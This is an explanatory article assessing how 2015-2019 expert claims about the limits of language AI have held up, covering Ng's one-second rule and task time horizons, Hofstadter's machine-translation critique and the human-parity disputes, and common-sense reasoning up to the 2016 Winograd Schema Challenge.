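# How expert claims from 2015 to 2019 about the limits of language AI have held up

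## Language AI in the late 2010s and how to score a claim about its limits

Between about 2015 and 2019, linguists, cognitive scientists, AI researchers, lawyers and economists published many statements about what language software could not do, such as translate well, use common sense, follow a story, argue a legal case or hold a conversation. A limit claim is a statement that some kind of AI system cannot do a task, or will not do it by some date. Most of these claims can now be judged, but this takes some care because their authors were often asserting different things. Some were describing the programs of the day, while others were making predictions or arguing that no machine could ever do the task.

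### The systems people were describing

Older language software relied on hand-written rules or on counts of which words tend to occur together. A neural network instead contains many adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Each word enters the network as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which training also adjusts. Words that occur in similar settings end up with similar vectors. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give the example of Tuesday and Thursday. If the two words have nearly the same vector, whatever the network has learned about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule.

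In 2015 the usual way to handle a whole sentence was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a vector that summarizes what it has read so far. For translation, one recurrent network read the source sentence and a second one wrote the target sentence from the summary. The weakness was that by word forty, the summary still had to hold everything that mattered about word two. Researchers eased the problem with attention, which lets the network look back at every earlier position and pick out the relevant ones.

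The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and keeps the attention. Each position $i$ in the text produces three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

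Real systems also divide the products by a constant to keep them in a workable range. In "she moored the boat at the bank", the position for "bank" can put most of its weight on "moored" and "boat", so that its new vector $o_i$ is closer to the riverside meaning than the financial one. A Transformer stacks many layers of this calculation. During training, no position has to wait for the one before it, so graphics chips can process all the positions in parallel, which made much larger networks practical.

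The source of the training signal also changed. The standard method in 2016 was supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese internet company Baidu, described it for business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) as software that takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. He called its need for large amounts of data its Achilles' heel, and gave the example of a speech recogniser, which needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. Bengio and colleagues noted that a label sorting an example into one of $N$ categories conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A program learning to sort articles into eight topics therefore gets at most three bits from each article's label. If engineers instead hide some of the words in ordinary text and train the network to fill them in, the whole text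 supplies a training signal without anyone having to label it.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned in this way, by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. Engineers then tuned it for a particular job, such as answering questions about a passage, with a much smaller set of labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, learned to predict the next word from the words before it, so it could also write. Given an opening, it produced a continuation that was often fluent for a paragraph or so before it drifted off topic or contradicted itself.

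After 2019 developers scaled up these models with more computation, more data and larger networks, using much the same method. They then used example answers and people's ratings to train the models to follow instructions, and the result reached the public as ChatGPT in 2022. From about 2024 they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Developers also built systems called agents by giving models tools such as a browser or a command line, so that a model could act, look at the result and try again. People dispute whether such a system is still the kind of thing critics were writing about in 2018, and some verdicts depend on the answer.

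### Kinds of limit claim

It helps to sort the claims by what would count as evidence against them.

- A present-tense claim covers the systems that exist when someone makes it. Ng told a Stanford audience in 2017 that AI was "still extremely limited today relative to what human intelligence is", as Lynch (2017) reported.
- A dated forecast gives a year. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years. It took forty.
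- A method claim concerns one way of building AI. Language Log's *All problems are not solved*, an April 2018 post on a linguistics blog, carried the summary of a talk by Richard Sproat on how speech software reads out numbers and abbreviations. Neural networks did this very well but would occasionally read "kB" as "hectare". Sproat's remedy was to add a small grammar that blocks silly readings, "a purely neural approach being apparently impossible at present".
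- A missing-ingredient argument infers that a system cannot do a task because it lacks something the task requires. Bill Benzon, commenting under the same post, guessed that common sense consists largely of picture-like models of the world, which computers do not have when they go through online text.
- An impossibility claim covers every machine and every method, for example "no machine will ever hold a real conversation".
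- A job claim is about how much of an occupation's work software will take over. Ng argued in talks that a security guard's watching is a string of one-second judgments, so that software could do a lot of the job.

A single working system refutes an impossibility claim. A method claim is harder to score, because people can disagree about whether the working system used the method in question. Missing-ingredient arguments rest on two premises, that the task needs the ingredient and that the system lacks it. If a system later does the task, at least one premise was wrong, but we can't tell which from the success alone. If a system showed common sense, for example, Benzon's conclusion would be wrong, but we wouldn't know whether common sense never required picture-like models or the network had built something like them out of text.

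### Four verdicts

Each claim gets one of four verdicts, as of December 2026. A claim has held if it is still true. It is overtaken if it was true when its author made it but no longer is. It has failed if the thing it ruled out has happened. It is not scorable if no observable result would settle it. For example, "computers do not really understand language" is not scorable unless its author names something that a system without understanding could not do.

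The line between overtaken and failed is the one that people most often blur. Take two sentences that someone might have written in 2017: "no current program can summarise a novel" and "no neural network will ever summarise a novel". Once a neural network summarises novels, the second sentence has failed. The first is merely out of date, and its author has nothing to retract. (A present-tense claim can fail outright too, if some program was already doing the task and the author had missed it.)

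This is why words like "currently", "thus far" and "at present" affect the verdict. Sproat's sentence has two hedges, "apparently" and "at present". Without them it would be a claim about what neural networks can ever do, which Sproat did not make. Because the sentence is hedged, the worst verdict it could get if a later purely neural system succeeded is "overtaken".

A claim hedged to cover only the present gives readers very little to plan with, so if it has been overtaken, it matters how long it stayed true. Someone who drafts a regulation or chooses a career around "software cannot do this yet" is in a very different position if that stays true for ten years rather than one. Even specialists' claims can now be overtaken quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, cited results from February in giving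 up the idea that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

Some predictions are too loosely worded to score directly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has persistently criticized relying on neural networks alone, published seven short predictions for 2024 and later counted all seven as correct. At Marcus's request, a critic rescored them with an inversion test, writing down the opposite of each prediction and judging which of the two came closer to what happened. Marcus had predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption". The critic took the opposite to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history, and thought this was clearly closer. Marcus's original wording was clearly closer on hallucinations (fluent but false output), for which he had predicted that nobody would find a robust fix. The critic's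 total was 3.25 out of 7, with the concession that a case could be made for 4, or at a stretch 5.

The inversion test is useful because it keeps a prediction from being scored as correct just because it is vague. But someone has to write the opposite, and readers next disagreed about how to do that. "Modest lasting adoption" might mean adoption that is modest and lasts, or adoption that lasts a modest while, and those have different opposites. Other readers pointed out that trying a product is not the same as adopting it. The sharpest dispute was over the prediction of no massive advance. Marcus had said this would mean no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and GPT-5 did not come out in 2024. The critic marked the prediction false anyway, because models trained to reason through problems had arrived that year and seemed a massive advance. Marcus complained that he got no credit even though the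 criterion he had named was met, and his complaint seems fair. It is sensible to score the words as written first, including any criterion the author named, and to use the inversion test only where the wording is ambiguous.

### A worked example: Ng's one-second rule

Ng's 2016 article said that if most people can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". This is one of the best-known rules of thumb about AI from those years. The article's examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

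Under this rule, AI can probably do any task that takes a typical person less than one second. This is a fairly optimistic claim about what AI can do, and it leaves open whether AI can do tasks that take longer. Treating it as a limit requires the converse, that AI can do only tasks that take a typical person less than one second, which does not follow from the rule.

Many people still read the one-second rule in reverse, as a claim that AI can't automate tasks that take longer thought, and the article gave them some reason to. Its title refers to what AI can't do, and Ng called the types of AI then in use "extremely limited" and saw no clear path yet to higher levels of intelligence. A talk report on the website of the investor Samsung Catalyst recommends using the rule to decide what to automate, which is only useful if some tasks fail the test.

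Take the sentence as written first. On Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous site that tracks AI predictions, it appears as a failed forecast, with 2021 as the year it was due, on the ground that automation of one-second tasks was still narrow and brittle by then. But the year is the site's own. Ng wrote "near future", which has no date in it, and "probably". For short tasks with words and code, the rule has held. The evidence comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who timed skilled professionals on software tasks lasting from a second to many hours and then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve

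$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is called the model's 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Tasks of a second or two lie far down the easy end of its curve.

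The same measurements show how Ng's claim has held up as a limit. GPT-2, in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, which is close to Ng's number. The comparison is rough, because the times came from professionals, the tasks were things like picking a shell script out of four file names, and a 50% success rate is too low for automating anything. Still, "AI does what people do in about a second" was a decent description of the best systems in 2016 and in 2019. It is now out of date, since six years after GPT-2 the horizon was 3,300 times as long. In May 2026 METR put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes these figures, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Of the 19 tasks in that set that take a person more than eight hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

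The rule failed as a permanent ceiling, even if benchmarks overstate what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside AI companies is much messier than test tasks and that agents manage far shorter stretches of it. Using OpenAI's internal data, Naam finds a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours to be 133 times too long. That still leaves about twelve minutes, some 700 times the one second in Ng's rule. OpenAI's estimates for October 2026 put the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finish without help at 35%, up from 13% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

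In a way, Ng's remark about security guards already described what happened to the ceiling. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and each step is a quick input-to-output prediction of the kind Ng described. Reinforcement learning and tools made it possible to string together thousands of these steps and recover from bad ones. Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in time horizons to better reasoning, greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes.

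The rule also assumes that human thinking time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. For software it is a decent guide, though an uneven one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The relation is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so difficulty for AI rises much less from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

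Outside software, whether anyone can check the answer seems to matter at least as much as the length of the task. METR's latest round of tests, published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

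Time horizons are little help in judging the security guard version of the rule, which is a claim about jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than real work and the people it times have little context for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

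### Which claims, and what is wrong with the sample

Nobody kept a register of what experts said about language software in those years, so a fair random sample isn't possible. Each claim scored here was published by a named person between about 2015 and 2019, rules something out for language software, and survives in its original wording, so that hedges can be taken into account. Optimistic claims from the same years serve as a comparison. The main weakness of this sample is that it consists mostly of claims people still quote.

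Famous critics are over-represented in a sample like this one because their statements circulate more widely. Hindsight adds to the bias, since people enjoy repeating a confident statement that turned out wrong more than a careful one that turned out right. The Language Log post that carried Sproat's summary also announced a talk by Michael Picheny, who granted that speech recognisers had matched human listeners on one standard test and then described what they still got wrong, such as accents and noisy rooms. A sober claim about limits like this is unlikely to appear in a collection of famous mistakes. The share of failed claims in the sample is therefore almost certainly higher than the share among everything experts wrote. Comparisons between kinds of claim are probably safer, but only slightly if people also remember boldly worded impossibility claims best.

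The claims also depend on each other. In that post and its comments, the blogger cites Marcus's January 2018 paper on the limits of deep learning, Benzon mentions having just read it, and another reader quotes its passage on correlation and causation. Their doubts about deep learning are largely the same argument, so if it proves wrong, counting three failures would make experts look less reliable than they were.

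## Claims about machine translation

The best-known claim about the limits of machine translation came from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and translated Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. Google Translate had recently switched to neural networks, and some journalists thought human translators would soon do little more than check its output. Partly because he feared the journalists were right, Hofstadter tested it on French, German and Chinese for *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*.

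### Hofstadter's tests and what he concluded

The French test begins "In their house, everything comes in pairs" and then lists his and her cars, towels and libraries. A French possessive takes its gender from the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean his car or her car. Google Translate wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. It also made "hers", which refers to her library, plural. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that distinguishes the owners, with *sa voiture à elle* for her car and *sa voiture à lui* for his. When Google Translate put this version into English, it made every owner male.

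The German passage, from a history of the Vienna Circle, describes nationalist professors after a lost war. One sentence means that women scholars were out of the question. Google Translate missed the feminine ending and translated it as "scientists did not question anyway".

Google Translate did worst on Chinese. Hofstadter tested it on a few lines from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang, in which her husband, Zhongshu, joins the committee translating Mao's selected works. The second half of Zhongshu's name is the character for "book", and the program rendered him as "the book" and then "the book of fear in the book". It also described him as a graduate student, though in the Chinese he supervises graduate students. Zhongshu says that a visitor thought he was getting an old court post, which Google Translate rendered as "South study walking". Hofstadter didn't understand that phrase either,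 but he learned from Chinese web pages that it meant a scholar who helped the Qing emperor draft official statements, and he translated it as "South Study special aide".

Hofstadter wrote that he had not hunted for bad examples, and that nearly every paragraph he tried from the books he was reading produced blunders.

Some of Hofstadter's conclusions were present-tense claims. He said that Google Translate processed only strings of words, without knowing that words stand for things, and that people were not yet close to replacing human translators. He also made a method claim. A friend had asked whether a database a million or a billion times bigger would let the program translate anything essentially perfectly. Hofstadter thought not, because understanding means having ideas, and even much bigger databases "won't turn the trick". He added a missing-ingredient argument that machines will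 translate novels, jokes and poems well only when they are "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", which he believed was "extremely far away".

Hofstadter regards the brain as a very complicated machine, and saw no reason in principle why a computer should not one day be funny or translate a poem. He thought such machines were far off, and added that this was at least his fervent hope.

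### Replies from 2018 and 2019

Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, replied to Hofstadter within days in *Don't blame Google Translate* (Language Log, 2018). Mair translated the Yang Jiang passage before looking at Hofstadter's version, guessed at once that the odd phrase was a term from the imperial bureaucracy, and translated it as "the emperor's literary aide". He objected to Hofstadter's standard, writing that nobody sensible expects a machine to match a skilled and creative human translator, and that Google Translate is useful for getting the gist of a text in a language one can't read.

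Mair also ran the Chinese passage through what he called the regular version of Google Translate. This translation gave Zhongshu a recognisable name in two of three places, but it still described him as a graduate student and rendered the court post as a "Southern study walk". So only some of the errors depended on the version of the program.

Commenters on Mair's post criticised Hofstadter's own translations. One pointed out that the German *am schutzlosesten* means "most defenceless", where Hofstadter had put "most likely to be dismissed". Hofstadter had also mocked the program for translating *Ungeraden* as "odd" and had used "undesirables" himself, but two commenters thought the word was a deliberate play on odd numbers. These criticisms matter for the rest of this section because a comparison between a machine and a person depends on how good the person's translation is. A doctoral student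 in language processing complained that Hofstadter's explanations of why the program failed could only be guesses.

In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit disputed the claim that excellent translation will come only with humanlike ideas and experiences, calling it "just an assertion". Shallit agreed that Google Translate did not match even good human translators, but argued that translation should be judged by its quality. He compared complaining that the program merely processes text to complaining that an aeroplane does not flap its wings. He also said he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. That example is weaker than it looks, since someone who has never fought has still been frightened and hurt. His better argument is that mediocre translation had already arrived without humanlike ideas or experiences, so it was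 unclear why excellent translation should need them.

About a year after the essay, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reused the his-and-hers sentence in *Making AI meaningful again* (2019). They had Google translate it into French and back, and got "his car and his car" and "their napkins and their napkins". A round trip is an imprecise test, because once the French no longer shows who owns what, the translation back into English can't recover it. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that nobody could list all the contexts that affect a sentence's meaning and annotate them in enough training data. They were probably right about the annotation, but the models that later improved translation learned mostly from unannotated text.

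Hofstadter's sentence is no longer much use as a test. His essay prints the correct French translation alongside it, so a current model's training data may well include both. This problem, called contamination, can inflate a model's score on any famous test item.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, two months after Hofstadter's essay, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals do. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give a system's translations and the scores they give human translations of the same test set. The test set came from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one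 English version at a time and rated how well the English conveyed the meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and the professional translation 68.5.

The same workers gave Google Translate's output from October 2017 an average score of 54.1. Hofstadter was therefore testing a product well behind the best research systems of the same winter. In the body of the paper, Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their result carried over to other languages or kinds of text, and they noted that parity does not mean the translations are free of errors.

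Microsoft released its data, and that summer two groups put the same translations in front of new judges. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences had originally been written in English. A translator had put them into Chinese for an earlier contest, and Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and is probably easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-processing researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. In scores calculated from these rankings, where higher is better, the human version got 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20 on text originally written in Chinese, a reliable difference. On text originally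 written in English, Microsoft's got 1.06 and the human version 0.77, a difference that could have been due to chance.

"Attaining the Unattainable?" (2018) also found this pattern in Microsoft's own ratings. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese, but had no lead on the others. In the paper's own evaluation, professional translators put the human version 1.05 ahead of Microsoft's, while researchers put it only 0.38 ahead, though agreement within each group was low.

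Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether judges' preferences depended on how much of the text they saw. They hired professional translators to compare Microsoft's translations with human ones, using only articles originally written in Chinese. Each translator judged some single sentences out of context and some whole articles. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese in front of them, and another four judged fluency from the English alone.

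| What the judges compared | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When the professionals compared single sentences for accuracy, they favored the machine by a margin small enough to be due to chance, which reproduced Microsoft's result. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of the 178 comparisons that were not ties.

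Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep track of the names it had used in earlier sentences. In a six-sentence article about a parking app, the human translator always wrote "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each of these could pass in a single sentence, but the inconsistency is obvious to anyone reading the whole article. In another article, the machine called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

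The two groups then wrote a joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing who had produced them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's and 81 of those by Microsoft's human translator. A second professional translation, which an agency had edited heavily for fluency, had errors in 103 sentences, and judges comparing accuracy did not reliably prefer it to the machine's. A finding of parity can therefore depend on which human translation the machine's is compared with.

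These studies were small, with a handful of people judging news translations in one language direction. WMT ran a larger test in 2019, when it changed its rules to use only texts originally written in the source language and to let judges see the surrounding document. Human translators then clearly outscored an English-to-Czech system that had beaten them under the old rules the year before.

Microsoft's claim was true by its own definition on its own test set. The title reads as a broader claim that a machine matched professional translators of Chinese news, and that claim did not hold up. In 2020, Läubli and colleagues made the opposing claim that machine translation "has not yet reached the level of professional human translation". The words "not yet" make this a claim about machine translation at the time.

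### Where translation stands

That claim is now out of date for the major languages. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reexamined the WMT contests in which annotators mark every error in each translation, including the human reference. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English, the direction of the Microsoft dispute, where the human reference came twelfth out of sixteen in 2023. In 2024, no human translation came first in any pair. The human version ranked second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, and the two human versions from English to German ranked sixth and ninth.

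Annotators found errors in 87% of the segments of that reference, so it may have been a poor translation. The human translations in these contests are whatever the organisers were able to commission, which is a lower standard than the best a translator can do with time and care. Microsoft's researchers had also complained of poor reference translations, and suspected that some crowd workers were pasting in machine output.

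The 2025 contest met most of the conditions critics had asked for in 2018. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers used whole documents originally written in the source language, chose hard ones where they had enough material, and hired professional annotators. The human reference was in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model.

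These results come from human judges, which matters because automatic scores have become unreliable at this level. In 2025, one system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in a reference translation with other names, the kind of mistake that revealed the machine's work in 2018. One widely used measure, which counts matching strings of characters, gave a higher score against the corrupted reference in 98% of cases.

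The claim that machine translation falls short of human parity therefore no longer holds for the languages in these contests, measured against the translations that organisers commission. It held for about four years after Läubli and colleagues made it. The complaint that the output was often unusable is also out of date. In 2018, for example, one of Mair's readers put a review of a restaurant in Taiwan through Google Translate and could not tell whether the reviewer liked the place.

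Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems still struggled with non-standard input, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender, the problem Hofstadter's his-and-hers sentence was about. Speech was the hardest material, probably because the systems worked from faulty automatic transcripts. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models translating scientific texts between English and Turkish were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

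Results in Spanish do not justify applying "overtaken" to languages with little training text. The pairs that Kim and colleagues ranked involve only English, German, Spanish, Russian, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese. WMT has begun to cover a wider range. Its 2025 contest included Maasai and Bhojpuri, and Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that the 2026 round would add Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Microsoft's original warning about scarce data still seems sensible for languages like these.

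Claims about literary translation are harder to assess. Literary texts were the easiest to translate in the 2025 contest, but this doesn't clearly refute Hofstadter, because the organisers had filtered the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty and had too little literary material to do the same there. The English literary text was the opening of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the Japanese ones were two short stories from 1938 and 1942, chosen partly for a style that modern readers find accessible. The result is decent evidence about ordinary narrative prose but weak evidence about translating Pushkin. Hofstadter's description of how a program handles a memoir is therefore probably out of date.

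Hofstadter said he would tip his hat when a translation engine wrote an artistic novel in verse, in rhyming iambic tetrameter "rich in wit, pathos, and sonic verve". Anyone can check the rhymes and the metre, but whether the result is art is a matter of taste, and he dismissed attempts to put numbers on translation quality as pseudoscience. Without an agreed judge, his claim about great literary translation cannot be scored.

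### Hofstadter's later views

In August 2022 Hofstadter again tested translation programs, giving Google Translate, DeepL and the Chinese service Baidu a paragraph of mock Swedish he had invented, with real grammar and almost no real words. He reported in the journal Inference that all three returned confident-sounding English, but the versions had almost nothing in common. One sentence was about voles, whelks or squirrel mice, depending on the program. Hofstadter took this as proof that the programs had no notion of meaning.

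It fairly demonstrates that the programs could not tell nonsense from Swedish, which any Swede could do at a glance. It shows less about how well they translated real Swedish, and he granted that they had "improved by leaps and bounds" at that. This concession is a problem for the 2018 argument. If the programs had become much better while understanding as little as before, then much good translation does not need understanding, as Shallit had suspected.

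Hofstadter had written that there were no concepts behind GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, but in a podcast interview posted in June 2023 he described it as traumatic to watch core beliefs about the world collapse, and spoke of AI becoming as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reproduces the passage in which he said, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it." According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post that excerpts the interview, he had been voicing such worries in private since at least 2014. These private worries fit the mixture of dread and hope in the *Atlantic* essay, and are a reason to give its confident tone a little less weight.

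Hofstadter remained critical. Soon afterwards, he warned that systems with no experience of the world beyond text should not be accepted as reliable authorities on it, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023).

Hofstadter's forecast of "extremely far away" is vague, but he had given up the spirit of it within six years, and machine translation now matches or exceeds the quality of commissioned professional translators in many languages. He had argued that good translation requires understanding and that machines lack it. For ordinary translation, that argument failed, though the machines' success does not show which of the two premises was wrong. In 2022, Hofstadter was still sure that programs had no ideas, but a year later he sounded much less sure.

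Hofstadter's claim about method has held up better, if read literally. When a friend asked whether bigger databases would let a system translate *anything*, *essentially perfectly*, he said no, and no system does that. His reason looks much weaker. He traced all of machine translation's problems to a lack of ideas, but many of those problems shrank after developers trained larger networks on far more text. Developers also changed the training in other ways, so it isn't clear that bigger databases alone caused the improvement.

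### Replacing translators

Hofstadter was relieved in 2018 to find that machines were not close to replacing human translators. He dreaded a milder change, in which translators would become "mere quality controllers and glitch fixers" within a few years.

Läubli and colleagues noted that by 2020 translators were doing many jobs by post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. They warned that traces of the machine translation can survive the corrections. Philipp Angermeyer, commenting on a Language Log post, objected to public institutions using Google Translate to save the cost of translators or interpreters, because staff who cannot read the output do not know when it is gibberish. Researchers have since begun to automate post-editing. In a 2026 English–Turkish contest, a small model trained for the job beat GPT-5.2, a much larger general model from OpenAI, on a task that involved post-editing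 a translation with a glossary.

Machines have not replaced human translators outright. WMT still pays people to write reference translations and to judge the machines. The verdict on Hofstadter's narrow claim is "held", and the forecast that translators would turn into checkers has come partly true. This is the least secure of the verdicts on translation, because we can learn from a contest that a machine's version was better, but not how many translators lost work or took lower fees. A hospital or a court may keep paying a person to translate a text that a machine could translate equally well, because it wants someone to answer for the mistakes.

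## Claims about common sense

Hofstadter thought Google Translate failed because it had no ideas about the world its sentences described. Other critics complained more specifically that AI lacked common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and causes that writers leave out because readers already have it. Marcus and Davis, in *AI's hardest problem?*, give the example "You can keep money in your wallet". Hardly anyone needs to write that down, so a program that learns from text might never pick it up.

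### The 2015 survey

Davis and Marcus's *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2015 survey in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is the fullest statement of the problem. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University, and Marcus is the critic whose predictions for 2024 were hard to score. The survey opens with questions that nobody would normally ask, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin.

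Davis and Marcus wrote that "nobody has yet come close to producing a satisfactory common-sense reasoner". One of their examples was Google Translate, which in June 2015 correctly translated "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working" into German, using a verb meaning "labour" for the electrician and one meaning "function" for the telephone. When they added a few words between noun and verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", the program swapped the verbs. They concluded that it was using nearby words as a substitute for common sense.

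"Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence" (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gave five reasons for slow progress on common sense. First, researchers had barely studied many everyday subjects, such as how ordinary people think about biology or social institutions. Second, simple situations can contain a lot of hidden logic. Third, most everyday conclusions are only probable. Fourth, it is hard to decide how general a rule should be, such as whether a rule that a pin makes a hole in a carrot should also cover a finger and a knitted mitten. Fifth, there is a "long tail", a vast number of facts that each come up very rarely. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts would mention this.

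Davis and Marcus had doubts about both main ways of giving a computer common sense knowledge. One was to write it out by hand, as the CYC project had been doing since 1984. CYC had released about two million facts, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do. The other was to collect knowledge automatically from web pages. One program that did this had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" but none of "poem". Davis and Marcus called such programs impressive but "unlikely to suffice". They doubted that any single approach would solve the problem, wanted work to continue on all of them, and asked for benchmarks.

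### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had already proposed a test in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after a 1972 example by Terry Winograd. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), Levesque asks what we learn when a program imitates intelligent behaviour well by using "cheap tricks". Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, leaves plenty of room for such tricks, since a program can joke or change the subject. Levesque wanted short questions, each with one obvious answer that a program could not find through tricks.

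The best-known pair appears in a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the question is what is too big. The answer is obviously the trophy. The second sentence replaces "big" with "small", which changes the answer to the suitcase.

A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned, or the thing nearest the pronoun, would give the same answer to both sentences, so it would be right about only one of them. Over many pairs it would score about 50%, the same as random guessing, and to do better it would have to use the word that changed.

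The next simplest trick is word association. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can guess that "it" means the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues ruled out sentences like this one and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They thought that with both kinds of trick blocked, a program would have to work out that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

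They called such sentences "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They considered claiming that anything that passed the test was thinking, but settled for the weaker claim that it was behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. They believed the "most likely path to success" was to write commonsense knowledge in a formal language and add procedures for reasoning with it, but they did not require this, and if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

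### How the test fell

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in 2016, at a large AI conference. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that four teams entered six systems, which had to identify what a pronoun referred to in 60 passages, most of them from published books and articles. The $25,000 prize required a score of at least 90%, which the human test-takers had exceeded. The best system scored 48%, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Nobody reached the second round, which would have used true Winograd pairs.

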